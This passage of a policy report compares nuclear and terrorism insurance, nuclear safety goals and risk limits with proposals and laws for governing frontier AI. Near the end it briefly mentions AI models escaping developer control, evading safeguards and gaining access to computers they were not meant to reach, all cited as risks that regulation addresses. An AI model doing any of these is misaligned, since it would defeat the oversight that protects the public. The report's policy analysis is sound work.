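- If that is still too little, the owners pay up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
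- Above this, the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide disaster relief.

The owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, and the American Nuclear Society says they can pay in annual instalments. They therefore do not have to keep $15 billion in reserve. The next table shows how the layers would divide the damage from a single accident.

| Damage | Private insurers pay | Owners pay, per reactor | Unpaid unless Congress acts |
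|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | 0 | 0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | 0 |
| $16 billion | $500 million | $163 million | 0 |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $84 billion |

The act does not oblige Congress to pay the last $84 billion. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*, written when the act was up for renewal in 2005, Congress would "thoroughly review" such an accident and do what was necessary. That is less than a full government backstop, which is a promise to pay. In the act's early decades, the government promised to indemnify owners for losses above their private cover, but it phased this out and made the industry share the losses instead.

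Claims from the worst American accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, never reached the second layer of coverage. Private insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million, including lawyers' fees. They also advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families returned what they had not spent.

The cap gives reactor owners an implicit subsidy, because they don't pay for the risk of losses above it. Its size depends mainly on how likely such losses are. If the chance of a $100 billion accident is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the expected unpaid loss is

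$84 billion ÷ 100,000 = $840,000 per reactor per year,

somewhat less than the private premium. At 1 in 10,000 it is $8.4 million, and at 1 in a million it is $84,000. Not all of this is a gift from taxpayers, since victims would bear the loss if Congress refused to help. Nor would owners pay the full amount if Congress abolished the cap, because many of them would go bankrupt first.

In the second layer, an owner pays the same share whether the accident happens at its own reactor or at someone else's, so it bears only about 1% of the cost that its own carelessness adds to this layer. The other owners together bear the rest, which gives them a strong reason to want every reactor in the country to be safe.

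A mutual insurer is one way to act on that shared interest, because its policyholders own it and each loses money when another has an accident. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor. The only company that sells this insurance is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the utilities own. Its engineers inspect the plants it insures and can find hazards that a premium based on reactor size would not reflect. However, the mutual risks its own money only on damage at the site, not on harm to the public.

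### Terrorism reinsurance

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and reinsurers abandoned the market for terrorism cover, according to an American Bankers Association letter quoted in *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Lenders want commercial buildings to have this cover, so its disappearance threatened construction. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government acts as a reinsurer.

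The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the losses are large enough. Each insurer first pays a deductible and then a share of the remaining claims. Suppose an insurer has claims of $1 billion, a deductible of $200 million and a 20% share of the rest. It pays $200 million plus $160 million, and the government pays $640 million. The government can recover money afterwards, but at essentially flat rates that don't depend on how risky each insurer's business was.

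No attack has ever triggered the programme, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026). Nobody therefore knows how well it would work, but its existence seems to have been enough to bring private insurers back.

The programme expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it for seven years, and the Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September. The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). The House bill would raise the loss needed for certification from $5 million to $10 million for attacks from 2029, and would require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it was considering certification (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts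 of terrorism*, 2026). By early December, there were no reports that the two chambers had agreed on a common text. Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (The Indian Express, *US Congress lame-duck session explained*, 2026), so lawmakers may have to start again with less than a year left.

The owner of an office tower can do little to stop terrorists, so flat pricing does less harm here than it would for reactors, whose owners can do a great deal to prevent a meltdown. Flat pricing still does some harm, and Trout cites evidence that the American programme creates more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes in other rich countries.

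### When insurance makes accidents less likely

Spreading a loss among many people makes it easier to bear but doesn't prevent it. Insurance can even make accidents more likely, because an insured company has less reason to avoid them. Insurers counter this moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder, charging careless clients more, inspecting premises, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. They may also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

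Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insurance leaves the public safer than liability alone would. His answer has two steps. The first is to look for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance, since an insurer cannot improve on the behaviour of a company that already takes the right amount. He finds several that insurers could correct:

- A judgment-proof company ignores losses it could never pay, but a premium makes it pay for them gradually and in advance.
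- Safety research is expensive and also helps a company's competitors, so each company does too little. An insurer that covers several of them receives more of the benefit.
- An accident at one company can ruin the reputation of a whole industry, yet no single company has enough reason to protect it.
- Companies may expect the government to rescue them or compensate their victims.
- Managers tend to underrate disasters they have never seen, and many will have changed jobs before one happens.

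These problems are worst for large, rare accidents that injure outsiders. People who live near a chemical plant can't influence its owner the way customers can, by avoiding a product they think is dangerous. Trout calls an accident catastrophic if it costs more than $100 million, a much lower threshold than the millions of deaths that usually define a catastrophic risk.

The second step is to ask whether insurers will work to reduce the risk. That depends on the kind of risk, the policyholders, the insurers and the structure of the market. Competition can make insurers less careful, because one that ignores safety can charge less and win customers, and may not face the consequences for decades. A single specialised insurer has no such rivals and keeps the savings from its own research. He also favours making one party alone liable, and making it liable without fault so that companies have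 less room to escape claims by legal manoeuvres.

Insurance has had some clear successes in reducing harm. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled data from malpractice cases and turned them into guidance that helped to reduce deaths sharply. Research on environmental damage suggests that compulsory insurance can improve the behaviour of companies with few assets.

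Most of these successes involve frequent accidents. Insurers could learn from thousands of car crashes or malpractice claims and soon see whether a new rule worked. Trout sees the greatest potential in rare catastrophes, where insurers have almost no claims to learn from. He argues that insurers have other advantages there. They have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain, and regulators force them to plan for extreme losses. The European Union, for example, requires them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. This helps with disasters that come once in 200 years, but an insurer could meet the standard while ignoring one that comes once in 10,000.

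### The case against relying on insurers

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that regulation by insurance has serious limits. Everyone in this debate accepts that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often. According to Trout, the sceptics point to insurers that failed to control moral hazard or cooperate with one another, that underpriced cover to gain customers, or that encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to escape liability.

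An insurer's interests also differ from the public's. It can profit from a dangerous activity as easily as from a safe one if the premium is high enough, and it cares only about losses it would have to cover. A company that is much more careful than the law requires may reduce the danger to the public without reducing the claims its insurer pays, so the insurer has little reason to offer a discount. Trout concedes that insurers can at best guarantee a minimum of safety in such cases, and that cooperation of the kind seen among car insurers is the exception.

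Insurance does little against deliberate attacks, because people who want to cause harm cannot insure themselves against the consequences. The sceptics' examples make it unwise to assume that compulsory insurance will lead to inspections and research, though they don't show that insurers will always fail. A government would have to design the market so that insurers gain from reducing harm.

### What AI insurance covered in 2026

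In 2026, most insurance against AI accidents came unintentionally from older policies that neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent coverage". A general liability policy might pay if an AI system in a machine injured someone, and a professional liability policy might pay if an AI agent wrote faulty code for a client. Insurers had not charged for these risks, and courts tend to favour the policyholder when the wording is unclear. Employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the report, and several of these companies would benefit from a larger insurance market.

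Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In late 2025 the insurance data company Verisk was preparing new exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Other insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly, but the terms vary between policies. According to one report, explicit cover for businesses could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data on accidents and agree on standards.

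Very large losses are mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. These policies also cap the payment for any single claim. So a company may be insured if its chatbot misleads a customer, but not if its AI system shuts down a power grid.

These large losses are more likely to occur together because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. A defect in one model could cause claims from thousands of businesses at once, as with the software shared by the 10,000 factories. The 2026 report advises insurers to exclude failures that start with a model supplier, at least for now. It also warns that about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers stopped covering AI as suddenly as they stopped covering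 terrorism after 2001.

### A compulsory mutual for AI developers

Trout expects that this gap will not close by itself and proposes to make insurance compulsory for frontier AI developers. The requirement would apply only to catastrophic accidents that ordinary policies exclude, since he sees little need to intervene in the market for small ones. He would like the requirement to lead to a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own.

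He would also forbid developers to meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. If a developer paid $100 million a year to its own captive, the money would stay within the business, and nobody outside would examine the risk. In a mutual, the other developers would have money at stake and would know enough to ask difficult questions.

The usual argument for compulsory insurance, that companies could not otherwise pay, is weaker for the largest developers. Trout thinks Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each survive a $20 billion bill, though in 2025 he thought several start-ups could not. He relies more on other distortions: developers are racing for customers, safety research by one helps the rest, and many of their founders are optimists. A mutual insurer could pay for research that no developer would fund alone and require certain precautions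 as a condition of cover.

A pool of AI developers would be much smaller than the nuclear one. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, but five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount. The developers' risks are also less independent than those of reactors in different states, because they use similar methods and might make the same mistake. The pool would therefore spread losses poorly, and the case for it depends on whether it would prevent losses.

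It would also have to set a price with little guidance from past claims. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's accidents involved much weaker systems. They suggest that insurers base premiums partly on tests of the systems, as cyber insurers can with simulated break-ins.

Tests can reveal common faults, but they are a poor measure of rare ones. If a system fails in a fraction p of independent trials, its chance of passing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, testers need

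(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05,

which means about 30,000 trials without a single failure. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions of a real disaster. An insurer can still use tests to decide which of two developers is more careful, and for improving their behaviour that may matter more than getting the overall price right.

Lobbying is another concern, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to support laws that reduce what it must pay, as well as stricter safety laws. The developers who own a mutual would share the interest in reducing payouts and could lobby for it together. Nuclear power offers a precedent, since insurers and operators told the government in the 1950s that they could not go ahead without its backing, and nearly seventy years later the law still caps the industry's liability. Politicians might also treat compulsory insurance as a substitute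 for regulation. In earlier work, Trout instead describes it as a way to develop the risk models and safety methods that regulators will need.

### Fees set by a survey of experts

Neither a mutual nor a commercial insurer could cover a disaster that cost trillions of dollars. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers for such risks and charge them for it. Developers who trained models with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million.

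He wanted to avoid a weakness of the old nuclear scheme, in which the government set a reactor's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed rate. An owner could lower the fee only by building a smaller reactor, not by running it more safely. He also preferred his plan to Weil's punitive damages, because developers would learn from a fee in advance which dangers they had to reduce, while a jury's award would be a "very oblique and noisy signal".

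The estimates would come from a regular survey of independent experts, officials, insurers and the developers themselves. Nobody can reward the respondents for being right about a disaster that may never happen. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the MIT psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns

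ln(actual share ÷ predicted share),

so it scores well if it is more common than people expected. Suppose the question is whether the chance of a certain disaster is above 1%. If 30% of the experts say yes when the average prediction was 20%, each yes earns ln(1.5) = 0.41. Each no earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The method relies on the fact that people usually think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. An expert who believes the chance is above 1% should therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly common, and will do best by saying so, provided that most of the others are honest too.

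Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when the government calculates that developer's fee. A developer could then raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating the danger. Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent, fine those who colluded and pay whistleblowers.

The scoring method rewards experts for giving honest estimates, but the scores won't reveal a mistake that all the experts share. Honest experts can also disagree widely. In the forecasting tournament on existential risks, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', so the choice of whom to survey could change a fee eightfold. A fee for extinction would be a tax on risk rather than insurance, because no government would be left to pay claims.

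Some of the revenue would return to developers to support safety research. Under quadratic funding, each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million and no public money. The rule favours research that is useful to the whole industry, but a small group of developers could easily exploit it. Two firms that each planned to spend $2 million on their own project could instead each give $1 million to both projects. Each project would then receive $4 million, half of it from the government.

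## Safety standards, licences and risk limits

Liability and insurance change what a company pays for an accident but let it choose its own precautions. A regulator who sets a standard or refuses a licence makes that choice for the company, and so has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

American nuclear regulators put off this question for decades. In 1954 Congress told them to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the phrase. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and required defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that no single failure would lead to disaster. Nobody calculated the risk that remained. Fault trees gave engineers a way to estimate it in the 1970s, and after the Three Mile Island accident the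 NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed limits on it.

### The 1986 safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two safety goals in 1986. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity in other ways.

To measure this, the commission compared the plant's risks with those people already face. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. In guidance for new types of reactor, the nuclear industry translates these limits into annual risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt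 death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

Both figures depend on where people live and how quickly they can leave, so engineers can't easily use them to judge a design. Regulators therefore derived limits from them for events at the plant itself. The limit is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious damage to the core, and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before the people nearby can get away. The second limit is a tenth of the first, so the containment building has to hold in about nine out of ten core-damage accidents.

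The 1986 statement had also proposed limiting the chance of a large release to 1 in a million. The commission's staff spent years trying to define "large", found that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health objectives, and gave up in 1993.

A limit that seems strict for one reactor can allow regular accidents across a whole industry. The next table applies the three limits to 400 reactors, roughly the number now running worldwide, assuming every reactor is exactly at the limit.

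| Event | Limit per reactor-year | Average interval for 400 reactors | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 25 years | 80% |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | 250 years | 15% |
| Large release (1986 proposal) | 1 in 1 million | 2,500 years | 1.6% |

The actual accident record is somewhat worse than the figure in the first row. There have been three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, counting Fukushima once, which is equivalent to one every 17 years for 400 reactors. Two of the three happened outside the United States, under other regulators. Calculated risks for new designs are at least ten times lower than for existing reactors, but they come from the same kind of analysis that has missed accident sequences before.

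### How a company shows that its reactor is safe enough

The safety goals are not legally binding. A licence applicant must meet detailed regulations on design, construction, testing and siting, and the commission presumes that a plant that meets them provides adequate protection. In 1990 the commission decided that risk assessments were still too uncertain for their results to serve as licensing requirements. It uses the goals mainly to judge whether the regulations are strict enough.

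The numbers are still used in practice. A company with a new type of reactor can choose a method that starts from a list of possible accident sequences. For each one, its engineers estimate how often it would happen and what radiation dose someone at the edge of the site would receive over 30 days. They plot the results against a target curve, which allows only smaller doses for more frequent accidents, to see where the design needs more protection. They then add up the risk from all the sequences and compare it with the limits of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000.

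If an existing plant's estimated risk of core damage or of a large early release is above the limit, the commission expects the owner to make only changes that lower the risk or leave it unchanged.

When the commission itself wants an improvement beyond adequate protection, it has to show that the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the cost. Reducing the risk of core damage by 1 in 10,000 per year clearly qualifies. But a plant that already meets the limit can't reduce its risk by that much, so officials have to argue for smaller improvements on other grounds.

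### Britain's rule: as low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, an operator must meet the numerical limit and also reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts explained this standard in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a fall of rock. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

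The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divided risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It normally regards an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it usually asks for no further safety measures. Between these limits, the operator has to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk.

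Suppose a better filter would prevent £40 million of expected harm over a reactor's life. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator should buy it if it costs less than £40 million. In evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, British regulators suggested that operators should have to spend up to twice the benefit where the risk to the public was low, and up to ten times where it was high. The limit for this filter would then be £80 million at low risk and £400 million at high risk.

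The two countries also put the burden of proof on different parties. American officials have to show that an extra precaution is worth its cost, while a British operator has to show that it is not. This difference matters most when the risk is uncertain, because whoever has to prove the point usually loses. The British rule therefore leads to more precautions, including some that cost more than they are worth. It also gives operators less certainty, since an inspector can always ask for another improvement.

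### Individual limits and harm to society

The American health objectives limit the risk to an average person near a nuclear plant, regardless of how many people live there. A reactor that just meets the cancer limit of 1 in 500,000 per year would be expected to cause one death every 50 years if 10,000 people live within ten miles, and two deaths every year if a million do.

This weakness is much more serious for a hazard that could kill everyone. A 1 in 2 million chance of human extinction each year would just meet the American limit on prompt deaths, because each person's risk would be 1 in 2 million. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 4,000 deaths a year.

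In 1980, the commission's advisers had proposed a correction that raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident killing 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents killing one person each would still count as 1,000. The commission left this out of its final goals. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation does have a target for large accidents. Under its *Safety Assessment Principles*, the annual chance that an accident at a site eventually kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

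The American safety goals set no limit on land contamination, and NRC staff have noted that they also leave out workers and the environment. The health objectives can miss much of the harm from an accident. At Fukushima, radiation killed nobody promptly, but more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. After the accident, the staff offered to explore a separate policy on property damage, and most of the advisory committee supported the idea. In 2013 the commission chose instead to improve its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

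### Fukushima: beyond the design assumptions

Engineers design a reactor to survive a specified set of events, such as an earthquake of a certain strength. If the specification is wrong, a plant can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima plant off from the electricity grid. The emergency generators started as intended, but the tsunami then flooded most of them.

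The wave was more than twice as high as the one the plant's owner, Tepco, had officially planned for. But in 2008 Tepco's own staff had calculated that an earthquake off the coast could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres, slightly higher than the one that came. Managers asked for more research and had built no new defences by the time the tsunami struck.

A limit on core damage would have revealed this danger only if the calculation had included a realistic probability of such a wave. If the wave came once in 1,000 years on average and was certain to melt the core, the risk from it alone would be ten times the American limit, however reliable the pumps were. The regulator depended largely on Tepco for the information it would have needed to discover the danger.

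### Weak regulators and expensive rules

An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "man-made" in its 2012 report and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the regulators had let the industry resist or delay new rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

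Critics have made similar charges in the United States. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the campaign group Project on Government Oversight, claimed that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that reactor owners said they had made, and that another 76 had not been made at all. This shows how far a regulator may have to take a company's word, but it does not prove capture, since an unverified improvement may still be sound.

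Others accuse the commission of being too strict. If a rule makes nuclear power so expensive that a utility burns coal instead, the rule may cause many more deaths than it prevents. In 1980 the commission's advisers cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. They proposed that a reactor should cause fewer than 2 cancer deaths for the same output.

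President Trump took up the complaint about cost in May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300. He directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026. He also directed it to reconsider keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of the British rule. Deadlines can remove pointless delay, but they also give officials less time to find mistakes like Tepco's. According to the order, only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. This is weak evidence against the rules, because high construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged utilities from building.

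### Why AI developers use capability triggers

A nuclear risk limit restricts how often a harmful event may happen. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability triggers instead. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer has to add certain safeguards before going further.

AI developers use capability triggers rather than limits on risk mainly because capabilities are easier to measure. Testers can watch a model try to break into a simulated computer network, but they have no failure rates from which to calculate the chance of a disaster. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that limits on risk are better in principle, because risk is what people ultimately care about. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release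 decision, and suggest using limits on risk to help choose the capability triggers. Triggers are also convenient for developers, who usually choose the tests and judge the results.

A trigger leaves out most of what determines the risk. Suppose a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, 1,000 people a year try to use it for this, safeguards stop 99.9% of them, and 1 in 100 of the rest succeeds. The expected number of attacks is

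1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01 per year,

or one in a century. If ten developers offer equally capable models with the same safeguards, and each attracts as many attempts, there will be one attack per decade. Every developer has followed its own rule, but nobody has limited the total, which is the same problem as with the 400 reactors.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to two levels of capability. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The framework calls for safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability.

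In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it two days later. According to Axios, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Crossing the highest trigger changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it, which is how the framework is supposed to work. The public's safety therefore depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

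Anthropic had gone further and promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, less careful developers may produce the same technology anyway. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception, which allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But if every company reasons this way, none of them stops. A regulator can solve this problem by binding them all to the same rule, which is a better argument for legislation than any doubt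 about the companies' good faith.

### State and European laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law specifically about frontier models, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act covers many more uses of AI, but it places special duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet those duties. The table measures the computing power used to train a model by the number of operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

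| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Close to California's after amendments; the 2025 bill said 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Systemic risk", with no figure |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
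| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | Similar to California's | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep models secure |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
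| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The American thresholds are far below the usual scale of a catastrophic risk, which makes sense because an accident that kills 50 people may be a sign of a much larger one to come. SB 53 also covers only certain causes, including a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

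For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of turnover, in California. A company might pay the California fine to avoid a week's delay. The American laws probably depend more on embarrassment and the possibility that a court will later use a broken promise as evidence of negligence.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it writes, but lets it change that framework if it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking the law. Having to publish reasons still has some value. Phillips-Robins notes that giving reasons can improve government agencies' decisions and make it easier to hold officials accountable.

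California's law only requires a large developer to describe how much it used outside assessors, not to have an outside audit. The European code calls for independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer can't find anyone suitable. Illinois goes further than California or New York by making safety audits compulsory under SB 315.

### The White House Accord

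The federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can let officials examine powerful models before release. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. Trump cancelled the signing of that draft, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). The administration did not at first publish its framework for the reviews, and a group of organisations asked it to do so in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

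On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that the companies promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems;
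- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from both.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for the controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then.

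These controls resemble those for company accounts, but the Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. A technology executive told the same publication that auditors would need records of how a model was trained, how it changed and what it did after release. Without these records, an auditor would have to rely on what others report, like a nuclear inspector who can read about a repair but cannot look at it.

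Someone must also check the auditors, who may not want to offend the companies that pay them. Avani Desai raises this problem (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*), though she heads a firm that sells such audits and would gain from strict rules about who may do them. In October, California's SB 813 and AB 1405 created a system for approving AI auditors.

Crowell & Moring also warn that the companies' regular meetings to set standards could break competition law, and plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Companies that fear such lawsuits may avoid the coordination that would let them all be more careful at once.

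### Will Congress override the states?

A federal law could pre-empt the state rules, replacing them with a single standard. Attempts have so far failed or remained incomplete. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the administration's later moves was a statute either.

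The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report incidents, assess safety and undergo independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of any model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The nuclear regulator has a similar power to shut down reactors.

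The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft limited this to three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, at an event covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, answered that conflicting state rules would be hardest on small companies. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The burden on small companies is also a weaker argument against laws like SB 53, whose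 main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan has since proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if the new Congress passes the bill, Trump could veto it.

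### No ceiling on the risk from AI

None of these AI rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. SB 53's figure of 50 deaths determines which harms a developer must consider, but does not limit how likely those harms can be. If a developer published a framework, followed it and honestly reported that its model had a 1% chance of killing a million people, the law would not forbid the release.

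Before the amendments, New York's bill came closer to a limit by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but it gave no number. The European code requires developers to set their own acceptable level of risk in advance, and not to proceed if a model exceeds it. They may define that level by capabilities instead of probabilities. The Accord and the FRONTIER Act have no numerical limit either.

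A regulator who applied the American nuclear limit to AI would allow a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction per year. The superforecasters' median estimate for AI, spread evenly over the century, is about 1 in 20,000 per year, a hundred times the limit, and the AI experts' estimate is almost 800 times the limit. The regulator would have to stop the technology or reject the forecasts, and has no test that could show which forecasts are right.

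Nuclear regulators dealt with a milder version of this problem by limiting how often core damage may occur, because it is more frequent and easier to analyze than a large radioactive release. An AI regulator could similarly limit how often a developer's systems get past their safeguards or gain access to computers they were not supposed to reach, since these failures are frequent enough to count. The limit would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the weaknesses that cause these failures would also cause a catastrophe, and only if developers report the failures honestly.

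## Research review, public programmes and treaties

Regulators have no power over an asteroid, a foreign weapons programme or a laboratory that a treaty protects from the courts. Posner proposed new institutions for hazards like these. According to Stone, Posner offered them for discussion and did not expect governments to adopt them at once.

### Posner's proposals

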